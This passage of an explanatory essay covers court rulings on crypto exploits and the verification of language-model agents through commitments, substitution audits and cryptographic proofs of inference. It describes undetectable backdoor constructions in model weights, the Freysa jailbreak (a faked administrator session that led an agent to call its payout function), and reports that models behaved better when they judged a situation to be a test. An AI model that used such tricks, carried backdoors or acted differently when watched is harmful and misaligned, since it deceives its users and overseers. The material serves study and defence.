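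That last point is weak by itself, because a visitor who shows a fake badge to an inattentive guard has still tried to deceive him. The relay also released the block only because it had received a signature. Much therefore depends on what the signer promised by signing, and Clarke had little to go on except the software's rules, which set a penalty of 1 ether for breaking the promise, a very small amount compared with the 25 million dollars gained.

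She contrasted the case with spoofing, in which traders on a regulated market place orders they intend to cancel. The rules of those markets forbid this, so placing an order implies that the trader means it. No comparable rules bound the brothers on Ethereum, and the documents shown at trial described how the software worked, not how people should behave. Prosecutors had relied on what critics called an "honest validator" theory. *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) reports that Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center, a policy group, had worried that the theory would let the government write its own code of conduct for validators.

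Despite that headline, Clarke didn't rule that code is law. Toon quotes her as saying the opinion doesn't address whether the conduct was "right or moral, or even whether it violated uncharged crimes".

### Mango Markets: what "borrow" means

Mango Markets, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, let users borrow against the value of their positions, including bets on the price of its own token, MNGO. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg took advantage of this without needing a bug in the code. He used two accounts to place such bets with himself, then bought MNGO on other exchanges to raise the price that Mango's oracle reported.

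Suppose, in round numbers, that his first account sells his second a bet on 400 million MNGO at 4 cents each. If he pushes the price to 54 cents, the second account shows a profit of 200 million dollars and the first an equal loss. He borrows 110 million dollars against the profit, withdraws the money, and abandons both accounts. Once the price collapses, the profit that secured the loan is gone, and other users' deposits are missing.

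Eisenberg took about 110 million dollars and called it a legal trading strategy. In 2024 a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Man Convicted for $110M Cryptocurrency Scheme*. Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions in May 2025, for two different reasons.

The judge vacated the two commodities convictions because the government had tried them in the wrong district. This ruling didn't depend on the code, and prosecutors could in principle retry the charges elsewhere. According to WilmerHale, the judge also didn't treat Mango's functions as relevant to whether Eisenberg's trades on other exchanges were lawful. People who traded MNGO on those exchanges hadn't accepted Mango's rules, even if Mango's users had.

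Judge Subramanian acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* quotes the judge's reasoning. Mango had no terms of service, and nothing at trial showed that its "borrow" function came with a duty to repay. The button could equally have been labeled "access collateral". Eisenberg hadn't lied about his collateral either, because the platform itself measured the collateral's value.

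Prosecutors appealed, and in a December 2025 filing they argued that borrowing something ordinarily means intending to give it back. Mango's user guide also said that borrowers must pay interest and keep their accounts healthy until they repaid. The prosecutors compared Mango's program to the software banks use to approve loans, and pointed out that people could pause it, as they did after the attack. This is a strong argument, because a customer who lies on a bank's online form can't excuse himself by saying that only a computer read it. But the comparison only works if the borrower lied, and he may not have if the user guide merely describes how the software works, as Clarke later said of the evidence about Ethereum.

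### Why the results differed

| | Spalletta | Peraire-Bueno | Eisenberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they exploited | A faulty check in a contract | A missing check in a relay | A price they could move |
| Main charge at issue | Computer fraud | Wire fraud | Wire fraud |
| What it turned on | Damage to a computer | A false statement that mattered | A false statement that mattered |
| Jury | Guilty | No verdict | Guilty |
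| Judge | Sentencing in February 2027 | Acquittal | Acquittal, under appeal |

The charge explains most of the difference. The borrower who made 99 extra calls to `repay` made no false statement to anyone, so a wire-fraud case against her would probably fail under Clarke's and Subramanian's reasoning. A computer-fraud charge wouldn't require a false statement, and her conduct looks a lot like Spalletta's.

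The defendants' conduct explains less of the difference in outcomes. Spalletta relied on an obvious mistake in a program, whereas Eisenberg used Mango's functions as its developers had written them. But the Peraire-Bueno brothers also exploited a software bug, and they went free. Clarke did not decide whether another charge would have applied.

Neither judge held that people may do whatever a program permits. Both asked what the defendants had told their victims, but because there were no terms of use, they had little besides the code to help them interpret the defendants' actions. Steptoe suggests that clearer exchange rules might have brought the Peraire-Bueno case closer to spoofing. If Mango had made users promise to repay before they borrowed, Eisenberg's wire-fraud conviction would have been much harder to overturn. So a project that declares its code to be the whole agreement may give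 up some of its users' protection against fraud.

### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

Most disputes over code will be civil cases about money. The leading one on trades between programs is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's highest court decided in 2020. It concerned an ordinary online exchange rather than a blockchain contract, but the programs were deterministic and no person approved the trades.

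Quoine ran the exchange, and B2C2 was a trading firm that used it. In April 2017 a mistake by Quoine cut its platform off from outside prices, and the list of offers nearly emptied. When B2C2's program lacked data, it fell back on offering ether at 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the market price. Quoine's system was automatically closing other customers' positions, and it bought about 309 ether for them at roughly that price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

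Contract law can release someone from a bargain made by mistake if the other side knew of the mistake. No human knew of these trades when they took place, so the court considered what the programmer of B2C2's software knew and intended up to that time. Quoine might have won if he had set the price of 10 bitcoin expecting that only a mistaken buyer would accept it, and meaning to profit from that, but the court found that he hadn't. It also held that the buyers were mistaken about how the platform would behave, not about the terms of sale. Quoine's own terms made completed trades irreversible, so it broke its contract by reversing them.

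One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. Courts would cancel more accidental transactions under his test. The majority's test makes results more predictable, but it still doesn't help the borrower who wrote a script to call `repay` 99 times because she had spotted the bug.

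The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on law reform, similarly concluded in *Smart legal contracts* (2021) that existing contract law could deal with agreements written partly or wholly in code, without new legislation. To interpret a term in code, a court should ask what it would mean to a reasonable person who understands code. A term's meaning can therefore differ from what the program does. For example, a reasonable coder could see that `repay` sends out 1 ether on every call and still understand that its purpose is to return each borrower's own collateral once.

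The Commission advised parties to settle some matters in ordinary language, such as who bears the loss from a bug or a false oracle price, and whether the code or the text prevails if they conflict. It also considered what a court can do about a blockchain record that nobody can edit. The court could, for example, order the party who gained to send the money back in a second transaction.

### Code with no owner

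In 2022 the U.S. Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list because North Korean hackers had used the service to launder money. Six users challenged this in *Van Loon v Department of the Treasury*. The statute allowed the Treasury to block foreign "property", and in November 2024 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit held that smart contracts nobody can change aren't property, because nobody owns or controls them or can stop others from using them.

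The ruling depended on the contracts having no admin key. It didn't cover contracts that someone can still replace, and it didn't make money laundering legal. The judges accepted that their ruling left a gap in the sanctions law but said filling it was Congress's job.

People who lose money through such code may sue its developers instead. Buyers of fraudulent tokens on the exchange Uniswap couldn't identify the sellers, so they sued the company that developed the exchange, along with its founder and investors. An appeals court upheld the dismissal of their federal securities claims in 2025. In March 2026 Judge Katherine Polk Failla dismissed the remaining state-law claims, because providing a marketplace that swindlers used wasn't enough to make the developers their accomplices. The decision gives less protection to the developer of the hundred-borrower loan, because his own faulty code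 caused the loss, not someone else's fraudulent token.

### Which rulings bind whom

| Decision | Who must follow it |
|---|---|
| Spalletta verdict | Only the parties |
| Acquittals of Eisenberg and the Peraire-Buenos, and the Uniswap dismissal of 2026 | Only the parties, though other judges may find the reasoning persuasive |
| A published Second Circuit ruling on Eisenberg's appeal | Federal trial courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont |
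| *Van Loon* | Federal trial courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi |
| *Quoine* | Lower courts in Singapore |
| Law Commission's advice | Nobody |

Clarke chose to rely on Subramanian's reasoning, but another judge on the same court could reject it, which makes the Eisenberg appeal important. If the government wins, the appeals court can restore the jury's guilty verdict on wire fraud. The Peraire-Buenos would stay free even if a higher court rejected the reasoning that freed them, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Martin Linen Supply* (1977) that the government may not appeal an acquittal a judge enters after a jury has deadlocked.

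## What changes when an agent's logic includes a machine-learning model

Suppose the loan now has a due date of 30 June. On 25 June the borrower writes that her employer won't pay her until 5 July, and she asks for ten more days. The ten-line program can only compare numbers, so the lender sets up a software agent that uses a large language model to read her message and decide whether to extend the loan. If the agent refuses, the contract will sell her ether.

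She wants to know what rules the agent follows and whether those rules produced its answer. It may still be possible to prove that they did, but working out what the rules are is much harder, even if the lender publishes everything.

### What the answer depends on

A language model takes in text and calculates a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The calculation uses the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A sampling program then picks a token. If the model gives EXTEND a probability of 70% and REFUSE 30%, the program draws a number between 0 and 1 and chooses EXTEND if the number is below 0.7. A formula generates that number from a seed, so the same seed always gives the same draw.

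The model only produces text. The ordinary code around it, called the harness, combines the borrower's message with the lender's standing instructions (the system prompt). It may also add notes from earlier conversations, documents from a database, and the results of tools such as a price lookup. The harness then sends all of this to the model and turns the reply into a transaction.

Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, define an agent by its identifier, its keys, its declared capabilities, its model and its degree of autonomy. The borrower needs a longer list. If the lender wants his money back on time but also wants to look generous, he has several ways to get a refusal:

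| Part | Its job in the loan | What the lender could do if he were free to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Builds the prompt and acts on the reply | Ignore the reply and always refuse |
| System prompt | States the lender's policy | Add a line that tells the model to refuse large loans |
| Weights | Turn text into probabilities | Use a cheaper model, or one he has trained to refuse |
| Memory and retrieved text | Supply her history and other facts | Insert a false note that she has paid late before |
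| Random seed | Settles the choice between possible replies | Try seeds until one gives REFUSE |
| Tools | Look up prices and balances | Install a price lookup that reports 2,000 dollars |

The seed looks harmless, but if each seed has a 30% chance of producing a refusal, he has a 97% chance of finding one that does in ten tries.

### Committing to each part

The lender can rule out these changes with commitments. A commitment is a short published value, such as a hash, that fixes a file without revealing it. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes if each weight needs two bytes, but its hash is only 32 bytes long. Before the borrower signs, the lender could publish one hash for everything that should stay the same, and later publish another for each decision:

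```
agent    = H( H(harness), H(prompt), H(weights), H(tools), H(seed rule) )
decision = H( agent, H(message), H(memory), H(retrieved text),
              H(tool results), seed, H(reply) )
```

The hash of the weights should also cover the file that describes how the layers connect, because the same weights compute something different when the layers are connected differently. The agent's memory changes over time, so each decision needs a new hash of it. If every record also includes the memory left by the previous decision, the lender can't rewrite that memory between decisions.

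Neither side should choose the seed alone. Each could publish the hash of a secret number before the borrower sends her message and reveal the number afterwards, and the harness would compute the seed from both numbers. Whoever reveals last could work out the result first and stay silent if it was unfavorable, so the contract should count the lender's silence as an extension and the borrower's as a refusal.

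The lender may want to keep his prompt private. A plain hash doesn't fully protect a short text, because the borrower can guess some likely versions and hash each one. Adding a long random number before hashing prevents this. She can then check that the prompt hasn't changed since she signed, but she doesn't know what it contains, and it might have instructed the model to refuse from the start.

### What is left of the guarantee

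When every part is fixed, the agent's answer is the result of a very long calculation, and one can in principle prove that the calculation took place. Cryptographic proofs and attested hardware are both meant to show this without everyone having to repeat the calculation.

Having every node re-execute the model, as Ethereum does with contracts, would be far too expensive. A model with 7 billion weights performs roughly 7 billion multiplications and 7 billion additions for each token. Ethereum charges 5 units of gas for a multiplication and 3 for an addition, so each token would use about 56 billion units. At the gas price the lender paid to liquidate the loan, one token would cost 560 ether, or 1.4 million dollars. Re-execution also requires everyone to have the weights, and a company that spent heavily on training may not want to give them away.

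Even if the lender does publish the weights, the borrower can't read them as she read the loan contract. Compare them with an old-fashioned scoring formula:

```
score = 2 * income - 3 * missed_payments
```

She can see from the 2 and the 3 what helps her and what hurts. One of the language model's weights might be 0.0173, but its effect on her request depends on billions of others. Reading them all at one per second would take her more than 220 years, and she would learn almost nothing about how the model treats late employers. She can't ask for the weights' source code either, because nobody wrote them and no source code ever existed.

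Xia and colleagues argue that each generation of automated agents has been more capable and harder to verify than the last. Developers can formally verify a bot that follows fixed rules, but current proof systems can't do the same for a language model with 13 billion weights.

### Paying for one model and getting another

The borrower can still learn which model ran, which is useful because providers don't always serve the model they advertise. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists four possible substitutes: a smaller model from the same family, a compressed version with less precise weights, a model from another family, and a version with further training.

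Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, investigated services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 without disclosing where they get it. They found 17 such services used in 187 research papers and tested three of the services in detail, at 24 endpoints (addresses that each offer one named model). They sent each endpoint selected questions and compared its answers with the "fingerprints" of known models. Eleven endpoints failed this test, and another three gave answers that differed substantially from the official model's. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's service and about 37% through the resellers.

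Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a fingerprint match supports a claim about a model's identity but doesn't prove it. They studied an unregulated part of the market, so their figures don't show how often established providers swap models.

A provider who uses a different model for only some replies is harder to catch, because honest providers also differ in their sampling settings, and some add their own system prompts. *API-TAIL* (2026), by researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that allows for these differences. The auditor runs the advertised model on her own computer and measures how unlikely each of the provider's replies would be if that model had written it. She adjusts for differences that affect the whole batch, then counts the replies that still look very unlikely.

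When a different model had answered about 10% of the requests in a batch of 200, the test caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. In one set-up, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, it caught nothing. At endpoints that served only the advertised model, it raised a false alarm in up to 7% of trials. The test works only if the auditor has the advertised model's weights.

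Even a perfect test of this kind wouldn't settle the borrower's case. It could show that a provider sends a tenth of its requests to a cheaper model, but not whether that model wrote the one reply she received. A proof that tied her reply to the committed weights would show whether the committed model wrote it.

### Backdoors in a model that passes its tests

Even if the borrower has such a proof, the model may contain a hidden rule put there by whoever trained it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a company called Snoogle to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on applications it held back and finds it accurate, but Snoogle has built in a backdoor. With a secret key, Snoogle can make tiny changes to any application, for example in the last digits of the amount requested,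 so that the model approves it. Snoogle sells this service to applicants.

One of the paper's constructions works for any model. The tiny changes encode a digital signature, and a hidden routine in the model approves any application with a valid one. Nobody can forge the signature without Snoogle's key. Even if one application in a trillion had a valid signature by chance, a bank that tested a million would have a one-in-a-million chance of finding one, and real signatures are much rarer than that. But the proof covers only a bank that sends inputs and sees outputs, and someone who examined the weights might find the routine.

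The paper's other constructions stay hidden even if the bank has the weights and the training data. Snoogle uses the right data and the standard training method, but cheats when generating the random numbers the method needs. The proofs apply only to two simple kinds of network, one of which has a single hidden layer. They also assume that no efficient program can solve certain mathematical problems, including lattice problems of the kind that underlie some modern encryption.

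Researchers have since extended these results to larger networks. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, cover networks with many layers, as long as the first layer compresses the input using fixed random numbers and the later layers roughly preserve distances. The trainer chooses the random numbers so that a secret change to the input cancels out. With two inputs, a and b, it might look like this:

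```
first layer:    1.41*a - 0.94*b
secret change:  add 2 to a and 3 to b
effect:         1.41*2 - 0.94*3 = 0
```

The model then treats two different applications as the same. Anyone could find the change in this small example, but finding it in a model with thousands of inputs is believed to be infeasible. The tampered weights also follow almost the same statistical pattern as untampered ones, so even unlimited computing power would hardly help an inspector tell them apart. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in one of the 2022 constructions that lets an outsider without the key produce more effective trick inputs than the trainer could with it.

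In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in image classifiers of kinds in practical use. They added a faint pattern to some of the weights and covered it with random noise. On one standard set of images, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.5 to about 8 percentage points. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing. If the borrower had the hash of an honest original, a commitment would expose the altered weights because their hash would differ, but it wouldn't help if the original trainer had planted the backdoor.

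None of this yet gives an attacker a practical, provably undetectable way to tamper with an ordinary language model. Bogdanov and colleagues mention an earlier construction that covers language models, but it relies on a way of scrambling programs that is still much too inefficient.

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers an attacker who can only add labelled examples to the training data. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise a trigger, a defender with equally many examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the defender could learn to recognise the trigger of every backdoor that worked.

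This argument doesn't apply if the attacker edits the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers used in training. The defender must also obtain examples of the trigger, and an attacker who rarely uses it may leave very few.

You can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that gives wrong answers to 15% of additions. To add 7 and 5, you pick a random number, say 3, and ask the program for 7 + 3, then 5 - 3, then the sum of the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so if you repeat this with other random numbers, the most common result is very likely to be 12. An attacker who had tampered with 7 + 5 would gain nothing, because you almost never ask the program for that sum.

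The method works because addition has a simple structure. The paper's proofs cover tasks whose correct answers nearly follow certain simple functions, such as linear formulas or polynomials, but nobody has such a formula for deciding whether an employer's delay justifies ten more days.

### When everyone can study the model

A model can have no backdoor and still be easy to fool. In January 2024 Vitalik Buterin pointed out a dilemma in giving a model an important role in a smart contract. If the model is secret, users can't check it and might as well trust a company. If it is public, attackers can search for inputs that fool it on their own computers, then use them on the real system.

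Suppose the lender's model wrongly grants one in 1,000 undeserving requests, depending on how the borrower words them. Someone who tries 3,000 versions on a private copy has a 95% chance of finding one that works, and she sends only that one. If she has the weights, she can calculate which changes in wording most raise the probability of EXTEND, so she may need far fewer attempts. The lender's commitment to the weights makes her tests more reliable, because it ensures that the real agent uses the model she tested.

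Freysa, a game launched in November 2024, showed how this can go wrong with real money. An agent controlled a prize in ether, and players paid to send it messages. Its instructions prohibited it from ever releasing the money and included the sentence "This rule and system cannot change under any circumstances." The price of a message started at 10 dollars and rose by 0.78% each time. According to The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*, 195 players sent 482 messages before one of them won 47,316 dollars. Programmer Simon Willison's *0xfreysa/agent* gives the same counts but values the prize at about 45,000 dollars.

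Willison notes that anyone could read the agent's system prompt and source code. The winner sent a message pretending that the old session had ended and an administrator had opened a new one. In the same message, the winner then claimed that `approveTransfer`, the function that paid out the prize, was for accepting money, and offered to donate 100 dollars. The agent responded by calling `approveTransfer`.

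The harness ran as written, and a proof of execution would have confirmed the result. Players who had read the prompt knew exactly what the agent was supposed to do, but they couldn't tell from it what the agent would do. The `require` line in the loan contract stops a sale no matter what the lender writes to it, but a line in a system prompt is text that the model processes along with the player's message, and the model may give the message more weight.

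Hiding the instructions may help a little, but Freysa is not a good test of this. In the third round, the developers hid the prompt at first and revealed it over seven days, and a player still won $20,843. However, players in that round had to make the agent say "I love you", so the developers wanted someone to succeed. Newer models may also resist the trick that won the first round.

### What can stand in for reading the weights

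The borrower's most practical option is to rely on tests. A commitment makes the results more useful, because the tester can publish the agent's hash with them and the borrower can check that the same hash appears in the record of her decision. The hash must cover the prompt and harness as well as the weights, since the same model may behave differently with other instructions.

If an agent handles 3,000 randomly chosen requests without a mistake, the tester can be 95% confident that it gets fewer than one in 1,000 such requests wrong. That would reassure an ordinary borrower, but it wouldn't rule out a backdoor or stop the attacker who was willing to try 3,000 wordings. Testers can search deliberately for weak points, as the attacker does, but they can't try everything. Tests may also make an agent look safer than it is. In September 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their models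 sometimes wrote in their reasoning that a situation looked like a test, and tended to behave better when they did.

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal calculations. In March 2025 Anthropic's researchers published a method for tracing some of the steps one of its models took to reach an answer. They said the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours of work. A trace like this might reveal that the lender's model had refused the borrower because of her surname. It would be less useful before she signs, when she wants to know how the model will respond to messages nobody has written yet. The detectors' poor results against Choudhary and colleagues' backdoors suggest that deliberately hidden behaviour is even harder to find.

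For small networks, there are tools that can prove a property for every input in a given range. Take a single unit that decides on extensions:

```
score = max(0, 2*collateral_ratio - late_payments)
extend if score is at least 1.8
```

Suppose the collateral is worth at least 1.5 times the debt and the borrower has paid late at most once. The lowest possible score is then 2 × 1.5 - 1, or 2, so every such borrower gets the extension. A real network combines many units in layers, and the simplest tools calculate the lowest and highest value of each unit, layer by layer. The ranges widen from layer to layer because these tools allow for combinations of values that can't occur together, and eventually the ranges are too wide to prove anything. Better tools keep the ranges tighter and have proved properties of networks with millions of weights.

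Language models have thousands of times more. It is also hard to specify what to prove about them, since "a reasonable excuse" can't be written as a range of numbers. The lender could instead let a small network decide from the collateral ratio and the number of late payments, and prove that it treats everyone above a certain level the same way, but that network would not use the borrower's message.

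## Cryptographic proofs that a given model produced an output

Suppose the lender's agent refuses to give the borrower ten more days. The public record contains the seed and hashes of the model's weights, her message and the reply. This doesn't show that anyone ran the model on her message, and the lender could have typed REFUSE himself. A proof of inference, which proves that someone ran a trained model correctly, would rule this out.

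Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim as y = F(W, x, r). Spelled out, it is:

```
there are weights W such that
    W matches the published commitment, and
    y = F(W, x, r)
```

Here x is the input text, r is the seed, y is the reply, and F is the model's whole calculation, including the choice of each token. The borrower checks the proof against the commitment without seeing W or repeating the calculation. Validity rollups prove the same kind of statement about a batch of transactions.

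The claim can be true even if the input is false, for example if the borrower invented her employer's delay. It can also be true if the weights are badly trained or contain a backdoor, or if the reply is a foolish decision. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) presents proofs for reward models, which score other models' replies, and states that these proofs don't show a model to be well trained, unbiased or aligned.

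Liao and colleagues also found that a valid proof can be attached to the wrong request. They changed the details attached to an ordinary proof of inference in six different ways, and it passed every time. A lender could therefore attach to the borrower's case a genuine proof of someone else's refusal, so the claim has to include a hash of the borrower's message. In their prototype, the proof begins after the text has been converted to numbers, so someone has to check that conversion separately.

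### Turning the model into whole numbers

Weights are fractions such as 0.0173, and computers normally round the result of each calculation. Proof systems need exact arithmetic, so the prover (here, the lender's computer) multiplies each number by a fixed scale and rounds it once to a whole number. With a scale of 65,536, the weight 0.0173 becomes 1,134.

The prover then calculates in a finite field, here the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is prime and arithmetic wraps around at p. Solberg's system, Sable, uses p = 2,130,706,433, which is small enough for fast arithmetic on ordinary processors. The number has to be prime because the checks below rely on facts about polynomials that would otherwise fail.

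A dishonest prover could exploit wrap-around, which accidentally made Truebit's tokens free. In this field p + 5 equals 5, so an equation can hold even if it is false for ordinary numbers. Sable therefore limits the size of every number so that neither side of an equation can reach p. For example, the sum of 32,768 products of two 8-bit numbers is at most 2^29, about a quarter of p.

### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

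Most of the time it takes to run a language model is spent multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. If A and B each have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, their product C has about 17 million entries. Each entry takes 4,096 multiplications, so computing C takes about 69 billion.

The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much cheaper way to check a claimed product. Pick a list of random numbers r, one for each column, and test whether:

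```
A * (B * r) = C * r
```

Multiplying a matrix by a list takes only 4,096 × 4,096 multiplications, or about 17 million. The test does this three times, so it needs about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion. Here is a small example with r = (2, 3):

```
A = 1 2     B = 5 6     C = 19 22
    3 4         7 8         43 50

B * r       = (28, 38)
A * (B * r) = (104, 236)
C * r       = (104, 236)
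```

If the prover had written 51 instead of 50, the last line would be (104, 239) and the test would fail. A wrong C can pass only if its errors cancel out. A wrong row has at least one nonzero error. Whatever the other random numbers are, only one value of the random number multiplying that error makes the row's errors cancel. That number has p possible values, so the chance that a wrong C passes is at most one in two billion.

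*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Yunxiao Wang, 2025) uses a similar idea to shrink the proof itself, mixing the entries of each matrix using powers of one random number. For the matrices above, this cuts the number of equations in the proof from the order of 69 billion to the order of 34 million.

### How sum-check removes the need for the weights

The borrower can't use Freivalds' check because B contains the lender's weights, which she doesn't have. Even with the weights, she would have to do 50 million multiplications for every matrix of that size. The sum-check protocol leaves almost all of this work to the prover.

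It starts in the same way, with random mixtures of rows and columns that reduce the matrix equation to one sum of 4,096 products. To see how the prover can justify a sum, take one with only two products:

```
2*5 + 3*4 = 22
```

Draw a line through the first numbers, 2 and 3, and another through the second numbers, 5 and 4. The lines are 2 + X and 5 - X, and they give the original numbers at X = 0 and X = 1. The prover multiplies them and sends the resulting curve:

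```
g(X) = (2 + X) * (5 - X) = 10 + 3X - X*X
```

The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) is 10 + 12, or 22. She then picks a random point, say 7, and finds that g(7) is -18. To check this, she needs only one value from each line, 9 and -2, and their product is -18.

If the prover had claimed a total of 23, he would have had to send a different curve. Two different curves of this kind meet in at most two points, so checking the curve at a random point from a field of two billion elements would almost certainly expose the false claim.

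The list starts with 4,096 products. Each round replaces one binary digit of the position in the list with a random number, which halves the list, so one product is left after 12 rounds. The verifier then needs one value derived from the weights and another derived from the layer's input. The prover supplies both values, along with a short proof that they agree with his commitments. This requires a more elaborate commitment than a plain hash of the weights file, but if the model is open, anyone can still recompute Sable's commitment.

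With two possible lucky points in each of twelve rounds, a cheating prover has about one chance in 90 million of succeeding. That is too high if the prover can retry in private, so Sable uses random points from a larger field with about 2^124 values. As in a validity rollup, the points come from hashes of what the prover has already sent.

### Tables for the steps that aren't multiplication

Between the matrix products, a model applies functions that addition and multiplication can't reproduce exactly. Softmax, for example, turns scores into probabilities. Suppose the model gives EXTEND a score of 2.00 and REFUSE a score of 1.15:

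| | EXTEND | REFUSE |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 2.00 | 1.15 |
| Exponential of the score | 7.39 | 3.16 |
| Divided by the total, 10.55 | 70% | 30% |

The prover looks up the exponentials for softmax in a public table. *NanoZK* (Zhaohui Wang, 2026) uses a table of 65,536 entries for each function, and the softmax table covers inputs from -8 to 8 in steps of about 0.0002. The proof checks division by multiplying. To confirm that 7.39 divided by 10.55 is 70%, it checks that 70% of 10.55 is 7.39, within the permitted rounding.

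He must also prove that every value he used is really in the table. Sable does this with a technique called LogUp. Suppose a table contains 1, 3 and 5, and the prover looked up 3 twice and 5 once. He states these counts, and the verifier tests the following equation at a random X:

```
1/(X-3) + 1/(X-3) + 1/(X-5)  =  0/(X-1) + 2/(X-3) + 1/(X-5)
```

If he had used 4, which isn't in the table, the left side would contain 1/(X-4) and no counts on the right could match it. (Real entries are pairs of an input and an output, which the system first combines into one number using random coefficients.)

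This test can fail in a small field. If the prover used the false entry p times, the fractions would add up to p/(X-4), which is zero because the arithmetic is modulo p. This is possible in Sable, where a text of 16,384 tokens needs about 700 billion lookups, more than 300 times p. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into batches of about a billion and tests each batch separately.

### Joining the layers and fixing the seed

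A model has dozens of layers, and a prover who could change the numbers passed between two of them could still produce any reply he liked. NanoZK makes a separate proof for each layer and requires the hash of each layer's output to equal the hash of the next layer's input. Yunxiao Wang's system, ZK-DeepSeek, merges small proofs in pairs until one is left. Each merged proof shows that the two it combines were valid. Sable works backwards from the reply. The check on the last layer ends with a claim about that layer's input, which is the previous layer's output, so the previous layer is checked next, and so on back to the input text.

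The last step is choosing a token. The claim includes the seed, so the proof can also cover this random draw. Sable computes the seed from a number that the client supplies, so the lender can't keep redrawing until he gets REFUSE.

Wong, Ciampi and Sarkar (2026), in *Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference*, generate a separate random number for each step using a verifiable random function. Only the holder of a secret key can compute this function, but its result comes with a proof that anyone can check. The lender could then show that he hadn't picked the numbers, as long as he chose the key before seeing the seed.

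### How long a proof takes

Provers have become much faster since 2024. *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024) reported that zkLLM needed about 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion weights. Qu, Sun and colleagues then worked on the much smaller GPT-2 in *zkGPT*. Polyhedra (2025), a company that sells proof technology, announced zkPyTorch with its own speed figures, and *ZKTorch* (2025) tested several kinds of model.

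The largest model with a published proving time is Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Anthropic and its academic and industry partners released FlashProve, a prover for this model, on 2 November 2026. The FlashProve figures here come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

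| System | Date | Model | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to verify | Prover's hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 2024 | LLaMA-2, 13 billion weights | About 15 minutes for 2,048 tokens | – | – | A100 GPU |
| zkPyTorch | March 2025 | Llama-3, 8 billion | About 150 seconds per token | – | – | One CPU core |
| ZKTorch | July 2025 | LLaMA-2, 7 billion | 44 minutes | 23 MB | 100 seconds | – |
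| zkGPT | 2025 | GPT-2, 0.1 billion | About 22 seconds | – | – | CPU, 32 threads |
| ZK-DeepSeek | November 2025 | DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | – | Same for any model | Same for any model | – |
| NanoZK | 2026 | One small block of a model | 94 seconds | 6 KB | About 2 seconds | One CPU |
| FlashProve | November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens | 19 MB | 17 seconds | One H100 GPU |
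| Sable | November 2026 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 seconds | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU |

These rows don't all describe the same achievement. NanoZK's figure is for a single block 128 numbers wide, while GPT-2 has 12 blocks that are each 768 wide. Zhaohui Wang's time of about 14 minutes for all of GPT-2 is a projection. FlashProve's 9 seconds is an average over batches of 24 requests, and by default it checks only one token in each 1,024-token window, testing whether the model gives that token the highest probability of coming next. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but Solberg notes that it accepts some tokens that didn't have the highest probability. Sable checks every token, the random draw, and where the reply stops.

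Dividing a proving time by the number of tokens can also mislead. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured a prover called DeepProve on versions of GPT-2 and found that eight times as many tokens took only about 1.8 times as long, in texts of at most 32 tokens. This advantage disappears with long texts, and Sable takes slightly more than four times as long for four times the text.

Independent speed tests are rare. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) re-ran one prover on a model with 270 million weights and reached 89% of the reported speed. The company Attestable claims 53 to 77 tokens per second for another model, but noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* found that, as of 12 August, Attestable had published nothing that would let an outsider repeat the test.

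### What the borrower's proof would cost

If the lender's agent writes 200 tokens to explain its refusal, the proof would take eight hours and 20 minutes at 150 seconds per token on a single processor core. A larger machine could be faster, but a borrower whose loan is due that evening might lose her ether before the proof arrived.

With Sable, her message and the reply would fit easily into 4,096 tokens, so the proof would take about a minute and a half. Solberg puts the GPU rental at 6.4 cents. That is trivial for a decision about $2,500 worth of ether but a lot for a chatbot that answers millions of questions, because the proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the reply. FlashProve's overhead was about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary serving, and 94 times at the heaviest load.

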